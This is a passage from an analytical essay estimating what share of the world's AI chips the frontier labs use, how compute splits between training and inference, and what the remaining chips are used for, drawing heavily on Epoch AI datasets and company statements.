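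The objection is a good reason to judge sellers by development compute instead. Some of that compute has little to do with dangerous models, such as the part MiniMax used to make videos, but that justifies only a small reduction in the figure. Going by the three companies, development compute costs about four to ten times as much as the final runs. If SpaceXAI was similar, the development behind Grok 4 took roughly 1.5% to 3.5% of a year's capacity on the chips of late 2025, compared with a third of one percent for the final run alone.

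The size of the final run still matters because someone could obtain a lab's methods without paying for the research. A thief or well-informed competitor who had the recipe for a model like Grok 4 could skip most of the experiments and train it with something like 100,000 H100s in a little over three months.

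## What share of the world's AI chips the frontier labs use

The 100,000 H100s that could train a model like Grok 4 are a small part of the chips available to a frontier lab, but most labs don't publish how many they have. Epoch AI has one dataset that estimates how many AI chips have been sold, another that estimates who owns them, and a third that estimates how many the frontier labs use. The later datasets use data from the earlier ones, so an error in the sales figures can carry through to the labs' share.

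### Chips sold

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells from the compute revenue Nvidia reports each quarter, after subtracting a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives told investors about the sales mix, then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press and analyst reports. Its middle estimate of the H100's average price in 2024 is about $28,000, so $10 billion of H100 revenue that year corresponds to roughly 355,000 chips.

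Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. Counting a Blackwell as 2.53 H100s, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's, which is close for an estimate built from reported prices. If Huang is right, the world has slightly more computing power than the dataset shows, and the labs' share is slightly lower.

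The evidence for other chips is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's margin to production costs. For Huawei's chips, it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's totals include chips that owners have since retired, but sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small share.

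The makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### Chips owned

Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the companies, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia's products became a smaller part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was rushing to buy AI equipment, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. Epoch assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon.

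Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those were TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the top American hyperscalers.

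The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is unlikely to change it much. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024. Unless the true number was far higher, that is about half a percent of 20 million. Epoch AI gives no estimate for the chips rented abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, barely appear in this dataset, so Epoch AI estimates the labs' use separately.

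### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100s

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its total capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips roughly as follows:

1. It takes the 1.9 gigawatts to be the power drawn by computing equipment, without cooling. Allowing for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure moves the middle estimate to 1,950 megawatts.
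2. A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts for each GPU. Adding 14% for switches and other shared equipment makes 1,453 watts. The same sum for a Blackwell gives 2,090 watts.
3. A megawatt therefore runs about 688 H100s. It runs fewer Blackwells, about 478, but each is as fast as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of them provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents.
4. OpenAI rents chips on long contracts, so its fleet should resemble what Nvidia sold over the years in which it grew. That implies about 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell, or 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

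Multiplying 1,950 by 945 gives 1.84 million. This simple calculation leaves out the older, less efficient A100s that OpenAI probably still rents. The full model includes them and repeatedly samples each uncertain input from a range, which gives a median of 1.74 million and a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The estimate depends most on what the 1.9 gigawatts refers to. If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, including cooling, it had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gives that reading a 10% chance, partly because a second method with very different inputs supports the higher number. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing its year-end rate of spending by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

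### The other four labs

The December 2025 figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the December 2024 figures come from its documentation. All are medians, in thousands of H100-equivalents, and cover research, training and inference together.

| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 4.5 times |
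| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 | 3.0 times |
| Sum of medians | 1,464 | 6,127 | | 4.2 times |

The SpaceXAI figure is the firmest. Company statements mostly confirm that its two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and it probably had another 61,000 elsewhere, for a total of about 615,000. The documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 because it allows for the chance that the next group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running.

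The Anthropic figure is based on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch also assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic supports the result, since it alone held some 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents.

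Spending suggests a lower number. Anthropic's $7.33 billion compute bill for 2025 was about 45% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its chips are cheaper, which would explain some of the gap but might not explain all of it.

### Guesses about Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are harder to estimate because each shares its parent's chips with other parts of the company. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Based on Google's statement, half of those served Google Cloud. Epoch's model assigns DeepMind 35% of the Cloud half, for Gemini's business customers, and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.

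Both percentages are guesses based on some evidence. Google probably sells less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic does, which limits the first. Alphabet's accounts support the second, since a line that is mainly shared AI research came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on all its research and development. However, Google also has an advertising business about as large as Meta's, with recommendation systems that need many chips.

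The chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training uses roughly 40% of all Google's computing. Adding the model's allowance for business customers would bring DeepMind to nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, not counting users of the free Gemini app. Epoch AI notes that such a high figure is hard to reconcile with Google's even split, because it leaves very little for search, ads and YouTube.

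The Meta estimate is just as rough. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, and the model assigns 52% of them to its frontier lab, plus a small amount of rented capacity. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips that Meta added that year to the lab. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The statement also came before Mark Zuckerberg began hiring researchers for the new lab.

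### The delay between delivery and use

The five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's chips depends on how many of the 20 million sold were working.

After a chip maker books a sale, the chips often still have to be installed in servers, shipped to a data center and connected to power and cooling. CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that installation took about three months, and said later that year that it had cut this to weeks. Some delays are much longer, as in early 2025, when many of the first Blackwell racks overheated and their owners waited months to use them.

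A short delay between a chip's sale and its use matters because sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, about 4 million of them in the last three months. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million would have been working at the end of the year, and with two quarters, about 12 million.

Dividing 6.1 million by these stocks gives the third column of the next table. This comparison is slightly unfair because the estimates for DeepMind and Meta already assume a delay of about one quarter, and a longer delay should shrink the labs' chips along with everyone else's. The last two columns correct for this, using the working shares of Google's and Meta's chips that fit each delay.

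| Delay | Working stock | Share with 6.1 million throughout | Labs' chips, corrected | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 31% | 7.1 million | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 38% | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 51% | 5.7 million | 47% |

The corrected range is narrower, and the labs' share stays under half even with the longest delay. The delay is probably close to three months, since CoreWeave's installation times were falling and some chips first spend weeks with a server maker.

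The estimates for the labs themselves are also uncertain. If the errors in the five estimates are unrelated, the labs' total is probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million, which is 33% to 47% of 16 million. The labs' share would exceed half only if all five estimates were near the top of their ranges. Some errors also partly cancel. If Nvidia sold more chips than the sales dataset shows, Google and Meta own more too, so both the labs' total and the world's would rise.

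### Chips that the count leaves out

Epoch AI's total for OpenAI excludes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models on Azure, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them. Its total for Anthropic includes the chips other clouds use to serve Claude, because Anthropic does pay for those.

The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity in 2025. Including that many would add about 440,000 H100-equivalents and raise the labs' share of the 16 million total from 38% to 41%. Counting them makes sense if the concern is running current models, but not if it is building new ones, because OpenAI can't move these chips to training.

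The chips that cloud partners use to serve Claude made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025, assuming those partners brought in 20–25% of its revenue. Their share of revenue had reached 48% by the first half of 2026, so a tenth is probably too low for 2026.

The five labs also aren't the only ones near the frontier. Epoch AI (2026) chose them because they had the most computing power and because it knows the American industry best. It would like to cover the leading Chinese labs too, but even if every AI chip that Chinese companies own belonged to a frontier lab, including them would add only about five percentage points to the share. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models of their own, on an unknown number of chips. Leaving them out could matter more because they own so many chips, although Epoch AI thinks their labs use much less computing power than Google's or Meta's.

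Epoch AI calls H100-equivalents an imperfect proxy for real performance. This is less of a problem for estimating the labs' share of chips than for counting chips, because the labs mostly use the same kinds of chip as everyone else.

### Growth in the labs' share

The five labs' capacity grew about 4.2 times in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If the working stock also tripled, it was about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and the labs' share rose from about 27% to 38% during 2025. They would also have taken about 44% of the capacity that came into use that year, which is a better measure of how sellers are allocating chips now.

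This trend covers only one year, and the figures for 2024 are less certain than those for 2025. Google didn't say how it divided its chips in 2024, so the model uses a range of 25% to 75% for DeepMind's share. OpenAI's cloud spending suggests that it had 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, well above the 384,000 implied by its power use. With the higher estimate, OpenAI's stock grew only about 3.2 times in 2025, barely faster than the world's. The five labs' combined growth also falls to 3.8 times, so they still gained on everyone else, but by less.

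The lab estimates in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* were last updated on 9 September 2026, but they stop at December 2025. Partial evidence points to continued growth since then. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, even after renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. That rental gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Chips that pass from one of the five labs to another don't change their combined share.

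The world's supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, double what it shipped the quarter before. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of those chips will go to DeepMind and Anthropic, but all of them add to the world total used to calculate the labs' share.

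### How far the share could rise

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing faster than the industry. Suppose they start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

Share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. The same calculation for all five labs starts from 38% at the end of 2025 and gives 51% at the end of 2026. On that assumption, the labs will soon be the main users of the world's AI chips, if they aren't already.

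Their plans are consistent with this. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill, and privately forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told investors that Broadcom and two investment firms would enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The two labs had about 3.3 gigawatts between them at the end of 2025. Companies often miss targets like these, and nobody has fully secured the power and money needed to build data centers on that scale.

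Much of the remaining capacity is also hard to get because other customers hold it under long contracts. Anthropic rented from a competitor instead, but few owners have a whole data center to spare. Demand may also be rising for models that anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and companies other than the five labs run many of these models.

The labs' share can't keep rising for long. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip makers and data center builders can supply it. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling that computing power every year would then require investment in AI chips and data centers to more than double annually, even as chips improve, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

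## Training versus inference across the industry

Nvidia's accounts and estimates of each lab's chip use both combine training with inference. People often quote a single industry-wide split instead. Published figures for inference's share range from about 40% to 90%. Defenders of the chip sellers will prefer the higher figures, because answering a customer's question sounds more benign than building a frontier model.

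Engineers at Google and Meta produced some of these figures by measuring their own companies' machines. Nvidia and other sellers have estimated figures for their customers, and many later papers repeat those estimates. The measurements deserve the most trust, but the best ones are about five years old.

### Measurements at Google and Meta

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, measured the energy that all of Google's machine learning used during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In each year, inference took three-fifths of the energy and training two-fifths, as Patterson (2022) reports in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*. They counted every TPU and GPU in Google's data centers, along with the attached servers and networking, and could tell training from inference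 on those chips. Google also ran some inference on ordinary processors, and they estimated that energy from the time the processors spent on it.

The training figure includes research, development and testing, so it approximates Google's total development compute. The inference figure is probably a little high because some of the software that the researchers counted as inference also does other work, and they may have counted some processors twice.

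A split between training and inference could also look quite different if measured in operations rather than energy. Machine learning used only 10–15% of Google's energy in those weeks but did 70–80% of its floating-point operations.

Meta's figures show how much the answer depends on what is counted. They come from *Sustainable AI*, a 2022 paper by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues at Meta and Harvard.

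| What the figure covers | Data handling | Experiments and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all Meta's AI equipment | not counted | 30% | 70% |
| Energy use of one recommendation model | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Carbon emissions of five recommendation models | not counted | about half | about half |
| Carbon emissions of a translation model | not counted | 35% | 65% |

The 70% is the only figure for the whole company, and Wu and colleagues call that breakdown rough. It also describes how much power the equipment could draw, which may differ from how much it did draw. *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), a study of the energy AI models use once deployed, cites a 2021 Meta publication in which inference accounted for about a third of the company's machine-learning carbon footprint, which also included data management and storage. Inference's share at Meta could therefore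 be about a third or about 70%, depending on the measure.

Google took its last measurement 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Both companies' figures are good evidence about the industry when its main AI products were search, translation and recommendations, but weak evidence about the industry today.

### What newer measurements cover

Researchers have published plenty of data from GPU clusters since then, but little of it helps estimate the split between training and inference. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) accounts for the energy used by an academic cluster and sorts jobs into serving, batch inference, training and other work by keywords in the job descriptions, but warns that the cluster isn't meant to represent industry. A university doesn't serve millions of paying users, so its mix of work would be a poor guide anyway.

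Alibaba has released records from 6,500 GPUs that ran both training and inference. *Harvest* (2026), a paper on using spare GPU memory, notes that they reflect the workloads of 2020. It also cites newer records of GPU memory use from ByteDance and a large cloud provider. In one inference-only cluster in those records, GPU memory was 43% full on average. Inference chips may therefore do less work than their number implies, but these records don't show how many such chips there are.

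Google researchers found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that a typical text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. Calculating the split between training and inference from that figure would also require the number of prompts, the energy used by longer and more complicated requests, and the energy Google uses for training.

The best recent evidence for any single company comes from Anthropic's financial accounts, which show that at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving customers. That is almost the reverse of Google's old split, but a frontier lab spends far more on development than most users of AI chips do.

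### What Nvidia's executives have said

Nvidia's best-known estimate dates from February 2024, when Kress told analysts that over the past year "approximately 40% of Data Center revenue was for AI inference", according to the investor site CapEdge. Data Center revenue was $47.5 billion that fiscal year, so 40% comes to about $19 billion.

The remaining 60% presumably includes work other than training. Just before giving the inference figure, Kress listed data processing and a broad range of other accelerated work among the uses of the chips, according to a transcript of Nvidia's call. Data Center revenue also includes networking. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes growth to chips used for "training and inference" together.

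Kress called the figure an estimate and didn't explain the method. Nvidia could know a fair amount about its largest customers, since its engineers help them plan their data centers. Their orders also differ, because a huge training cluster needs different networking from a system meant to answer short questions. Nvidia knows much less about chips that a cloud company rents out by the hour. Even honest buyers can tell Nvidia only their plans, which can change quickly, as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows.

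Nvidia also had a reason to want a high estimate of inference's share. An investor in early 2024 could reasonably have worried that labs would buy chips for a few big training runs and then stop, whereas inference looks like steadier business because it grows with the number of users. But 40% was not especially flattering, and Nvidia had estimated in 2019 that inference was 80–90% of machine-learning work. The 40% estimate is probably right to within ten or fifteen points for its own year. That range is a judgment based on Nvidia's knowledge and motives, and no outsider has checked the estimate.

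More recent statements have been about growth. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in the company's results that demand was compounding across training and inference, "each growing exponentially". If both grew at the same rate, the split between them would not change. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held the same day, Kress told analysts that pre-training, post-training and inference were all still reasons to buy more computing power.

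By March 2026 Huang was putting more weight on inference. Mint's *Can Nvidia’s dominance survive the sea change under way in AI computing?* quotes him saying that "inference equals revenues now for our customers". Mint also reports that Nvidia's best-selling systems suit inference less well than training, which gave the company a reason to show that it took inference seriously. Nvidia's August press release for the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator it built only for inference, quotes Huang calling inference "the growth engine of AI". The same release describes Nvidia's main product, Vera Rubin, as a platform for both training and inference.

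None of these later remarks includes a percentage. On her first results call as interim chief executive, in November 2026, Kress described demand by type of customer, from hyperscalers and frontier labs to governments, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

### How old estimates spread, and what forecasts inherit

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), also led by Patterson, cited Nvidia's 80–90% estimate for inference as evidence that most companies spend more energy running models than training them. The paper noted that Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Alibaba had all designed chips solely for inference, so Nvidia was estimating the size of a market it sold to. A year later, Patterson and colleagues measured Google's own inference share at 60%.

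Later papers repeated the higher figure. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), a paper on saving energy, put inference at 80% or more, based on two 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon. *Power Hungry Processing* gave 80–90% and attributed it to Amazon's cloud business. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, says inference is "increasingly regarded" as the main source of AI's operating footprint. It cites two works for this, one of them by Luccioni and colleagues and probably *Power Hungry Processing*. Several apparently independent papers may therefore rest on the same two sellers' estimates from 2019.

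The latest figure also comes from a seller of inference servers, Positron AI. In November 2026 Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, reported the company's claim that inference now makes up two-thirds of AI workloads. The claim is hard to assess without knowing whether "workloads" means chips, electricity, money or the number of jobs.

Any forecast of the split in 2030 needs a starting share and a growth rate for each kind of work. The ratio of inference to training then changes like this:

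Ratio after *t* years = starting ratio × (growth of inference ÷ growth of training)^*t*

If Positron is right, the ratio of inference to training starts at 2 in late 2026. If Nvidia's 40% figure for inference was also right, and everything else was training, the ratio was about 0.67 in the middle of fiscal 2024. On those assumptions, it would triple in a little over three years, growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

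| Assumption for 2026 to 2030 | Inference share in late 2030 |
|---|---|
| Training grows 1.2 times as fast as inference each year | 49% |
| Both grow at the same rate | 67% |
| Inference grows 1.4 times as fast as training each year | 88% |

Changing the growth assumption alone moves the answer by almost 40 percentage points, and the starting share comes from a vendor that doesn't explain it. A forecast to 2030 should count for very little as evidence about how sellers' chips are used now.

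Training could grow a great deal even if its share fell sharply, so inference overtaking training would not mean that frontier training had shrunk. If both sellers' figures applied to Nvidia, its annual Data Center revenue from work other than inference would have risen fivefold, from $28.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $143 billion at the annualized rate of the October 2026 quarter.

### How reinforcement learning turns training into inference

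A larger difficulty is that much of the work of training a modern model now consists of running it. Reinforcement learning for a coding model goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. The model writes an attempt, one token at a time, and often tries out its code in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. Researchers call the whole attempt a rollout.
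3. A program scores the result, for example by checking whether the repaired software passes its tests.
4. A separate group of chips works out how to change the model's parameters so that successful attempts become more likely.
5. The developer copies the new parameters to the chips that write the attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Only step 4 looks like training to somebody watching the hardware. In step 2, the chips do the same calculations they would do for a paying customer.

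*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the clearest numbers on training versus inference. Beam's developers trained it on Nvidia's GB300, a version of Blackwell. Beam's reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million rollouts, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs running the model for each GPU that updated it. The last column below applies those ratios to the total.

| Stage | GPUs | Days | GPU-days | GPU-days spent generating |
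|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6,144 | 21.9 | 135,000 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | about 10,500 | about 28 | 294,000 | 234,000–248,000 |
| Total | | | 429,000 | 55–58% |

More than half of the GPU time in these two stages was therefore inference in the hardware sense, although no customer received the output. Beam's developers used the same type of server rack for both jobs, so purchase records wouldn't have separated them either. Beam is only one model, with about a tenth of the chip time that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and other developers may divide their GPU time differently.

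Whether generating text or updating the model takes up more of reinforcement learning can depend on whether the measure is operations or chips. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and a training update on it takes about six. If each generated token went through one update, the updates would account for three-quarters of the operations, even though the generating GPUs made up about four-fifths of the chips. Each generating GPU would then do roughly a twelfth to a sixteenth as much arithmetic as each GPU doing updates. That is plausible because a model has to generate tokens in order, while an update can process a whole text at once. The calculation leaves out text that the model only reads and attempts that the developers discard, both of which would raise the share for generating.

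When Kress gave her estimate in early 2024, pre-training still used almost all of the computing in a training run, so it hardly mattered whether reinforcement learning counted as training or inference. For Beam, reinforcement learning took more than twice as much GPU time as pre-training. Some of the growth that sellers describe as a shift to inference may therefore be reinforcement learning done to train models.

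### Synthetic data, coding agents and shared chips

Generating synthetic data and running coding agents for a lab's own staff raise the same problem. In both cases, the chips run a finished model, as they would for a customer, but the purpose is development.

The invented lab in the next table has 100 chips and uses four GPUs to generate for each one that updates.

| Work | Chips | What the chips do | Whom it serves |
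|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 40 | Inference | Customers |
| Pre-training and experiments | 20 | Training | Development |
| Reinforcement learning, writing attempts | 20 | Inference | Development |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 5 | Training | Development |
| Writing synthetic data | 8 | Inference | Development |
| Coding agents for the staff | 7 | Inference | Development |

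A cloud company that looked at the software on its servers would find that 75% of this lab's chips do inference, while the lab's accountant would count 40% of them as serving customers. Positron's two-thirds figure and Anthropic's accounts could both be right if Positron was counting what chips do and other companies resembled this lab. The accountant's method is clearly better for judging whether the chips help to create frontier models.

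A lab that uses the same chips for customers and research can also give its researchers the spare ones at night, and neither sales records nor chip counts would show the switch. The LPX is a partial exception because it only runs models. But a developer could presumably also use it to generate rollouts for training, so even sales of an inference-only chip would not reliably measure service to customers.

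### Why most training was not frontier training

Even if training, properly counted, took 40% of the world's accelerators, much of it would have nothing to do with frontier models. Wu and colleagues reported that Meta retrained the models behind its search service every hour and its translation models every week. The median training job for a Meta product took about three GPU-days, and 99% took no more than 125. Beam's reinforcement learning took 294,000 GPU-days on much faster chips. Meta ran so many product training jobs that they took up about a fifth of its AI power capacity.

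A rough calculation from the Google study suggests that frontier models used to take a small share of training energy. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020. If the April weeks were typical, machine learning used 1.5 to 2.3 terawatt-hours of that, including 0.6 to 0.9 for training. Patterson and colleagues put the final training run of GLaM, a Google language model with seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, at about 0.004% of Google's yearly energy use, or some 600 megawatt-hours. That is about 0.1% of the energy Google used for training.

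The proportion must be far higher now, given how many chips the frontier labs have, but other kinds of training continue. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that Meta thinks it can make its advertising models more than ten times as complex, which would require more computing for both training and inference. It also reported that most of Meta's new capacity goes to its frontier lab. Smaller developers train large models as well. Kress's list of model builders driving Nvidia's sales in November 2025 included Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

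An industry-wide training share overstates frontier training because it includes Meta's advertising models, and understates it if it leaves out the compute used to generate rollouts and synthetic data for a model like Claude. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody has measured either well enough to correct for it.

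## What the rest of the chips are used for

Roughly 10 million H100-equivalents, about 62% of the world's total, were working outside the five frontier labs at the end of 2025. Some were used for Meta's advertising models. Premise 1 depends heavily on these chips. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how they are divided among uses, but it lists likely ones, including work by smaller language-model developers, running open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and AI for sound, images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

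### Recommendations and advertising

A recommendation system selects which posts, videos and ads each person sees. Meta's central advertising model is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of parameters that store information about things such as ads and users, and billions more that do the main calculations. It learns from the content of ads and from data about people who use Meta's apps, including their activity history and location.

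Meta (2025) calls GEM the industry's largest foundation model for recommendations and says it trains on "thousands of GPUs". Meta doubled that number in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026). Meta had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents running at the time, so even 10,000 H100s would be only 0.6% of its fleet. Most of Meta's recommendation chips are presumably training smaller models, running experiments, or making the trillions of recommendations it serves every day.

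Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Meta's frontier lab gets slightly over half of the company's chips, which leaves about 830,000 H100-equivalents for recommendations and the rest of the core business. The plausible range is about 330,000 to 1.15 million. Meta's statement that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business doesn't narrow that range much, because core business spending includes non-AI spending. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, 70% of capital spending is on AI and 51% is on the core business. The 30% that isn't for AI all counts as core business, so AI for the core business could be as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of AI spending. If only 60% of capital spending is on AI, the minimum falls to 18% of AI spending.

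The same kind of guesswork gives Google about 735,000 H100-equivalents outside Cloud and DeepMind, for search, advertising, YouTube, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

The figures for Meta may already be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's recommendation chips grew about 2.7-fold in 2025, while its frontier lab's chips grew fourfold. Meta has since launched what it calls its first frontier model, and the split has probably moved further toward the lab.

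Few people worried about AI catastrophe have Instagram's feed in mind, but the attorneys general of nearly every American state dispute that recommendation systems are obviously harmless. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $18.6 billion to settle litigation by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. The litigation was about more than algorithms, and the settlement doesn't prove that the algorithms hurt anyone.

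### Cloud customers and open-weight models

Cloud companies probably hold most of the remaining chips. Hyperscalers rent chips out, supply their own AI labs, and add AI to their products. Epoch AI says the relative size of these uses is "quite unclear to us". There are also dozens of AI clouds. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active capacity, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the conversion rate Epoch AI uses for OpenAI's chips.

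A cloud provider with many customers may still rent most of its chips to a few of them. CoreWeave got 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from one customer and 20% from another. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. All other customers, including Meta, accounted for at most 35%.

Epoch AI's figures for Google also give a rough minimum for ordinary cloud use. Google Cloud had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents left after DeepMind's estimated share. Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs came to about 650,000 H100-equivalents, some of them at Amazon. Even if all of them had been Google's, around 460,000 would still have served other customers, which could include banks, drug companies or other AI developers.

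Some of these customers run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, either on rented GPUs or through services that the clouds host. Epoch AI considers these models not far behind the leading ones. Customers probably use them mostly for the same office work that people bring to ChatGPT. But OpenAI can close the account of a user who asks for help with a cyberattack, while the developer of an open-weight model can't stop someone running a copy on rented chips. Anyone worried about how people use capable models therefore has at least as much reason to worry about these chips as about OpenAI's.

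Nobody has counted how the rest of the chips are used. The nearest attempt, Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked at the hardware developers had used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Its researchers searched the models' description pages, code and papers for clues such as CUDA, Nvidia's software, but often found little. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly trained on Huawei's chips but hasn't disclosed this in its technical reports. Even a complete survey of training hardware would leave out the chips that run the models afterwards.

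### Other developers of large models

The remainder also includes frontier training by other companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers in principle, because their models are globally competitive, but the five-lab total excludes them, so their training falls in the remainder.

Chinese AI developers may not use many chips. At $2 an hour, the development budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai would have been enough to rent about 8,000 and 12,000 chips around the clock for a year. Together, that is 0.13% of the world's working H100-equivalents. Fifty companies of that size would need about 3%. The better-known Chinese companies are larger, but all Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and they use some of it for shopping, video apps and cloud services.

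American start-ups are getting bigger allocations. SpaceX is renting chips to one of them, Reflection AI, for $150 million a month. Google's deal with SpaceX is $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If Reflection pays the same price for the same kind of chip, it gets about 18,000 GPUs, or 45,000 H100-equivalents. That would be almost three times the computing power of the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known training runs when the model came out in 2024.

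A company that matches the 2024 frontier in 2026 adds little to the risk from models more capable than any before them. But such companies matter a great deal if the concern is that many people will have models that can help with a cyberattack, especially if the companies release their weights.

### Images, driving and biology

The evidence on models that produce something other than text is mostly single examples. Tesla told investors in mid-2025 that its Texas cluster, which trains its driving software, had reached 67,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.4% of the chip stock in use at the end of the year. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, led the development of Evo 2, a DNA model trained on about 2,000 H100s. Meta's tools for generating video ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, which shows strong demand but not how many chips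 the tools need.

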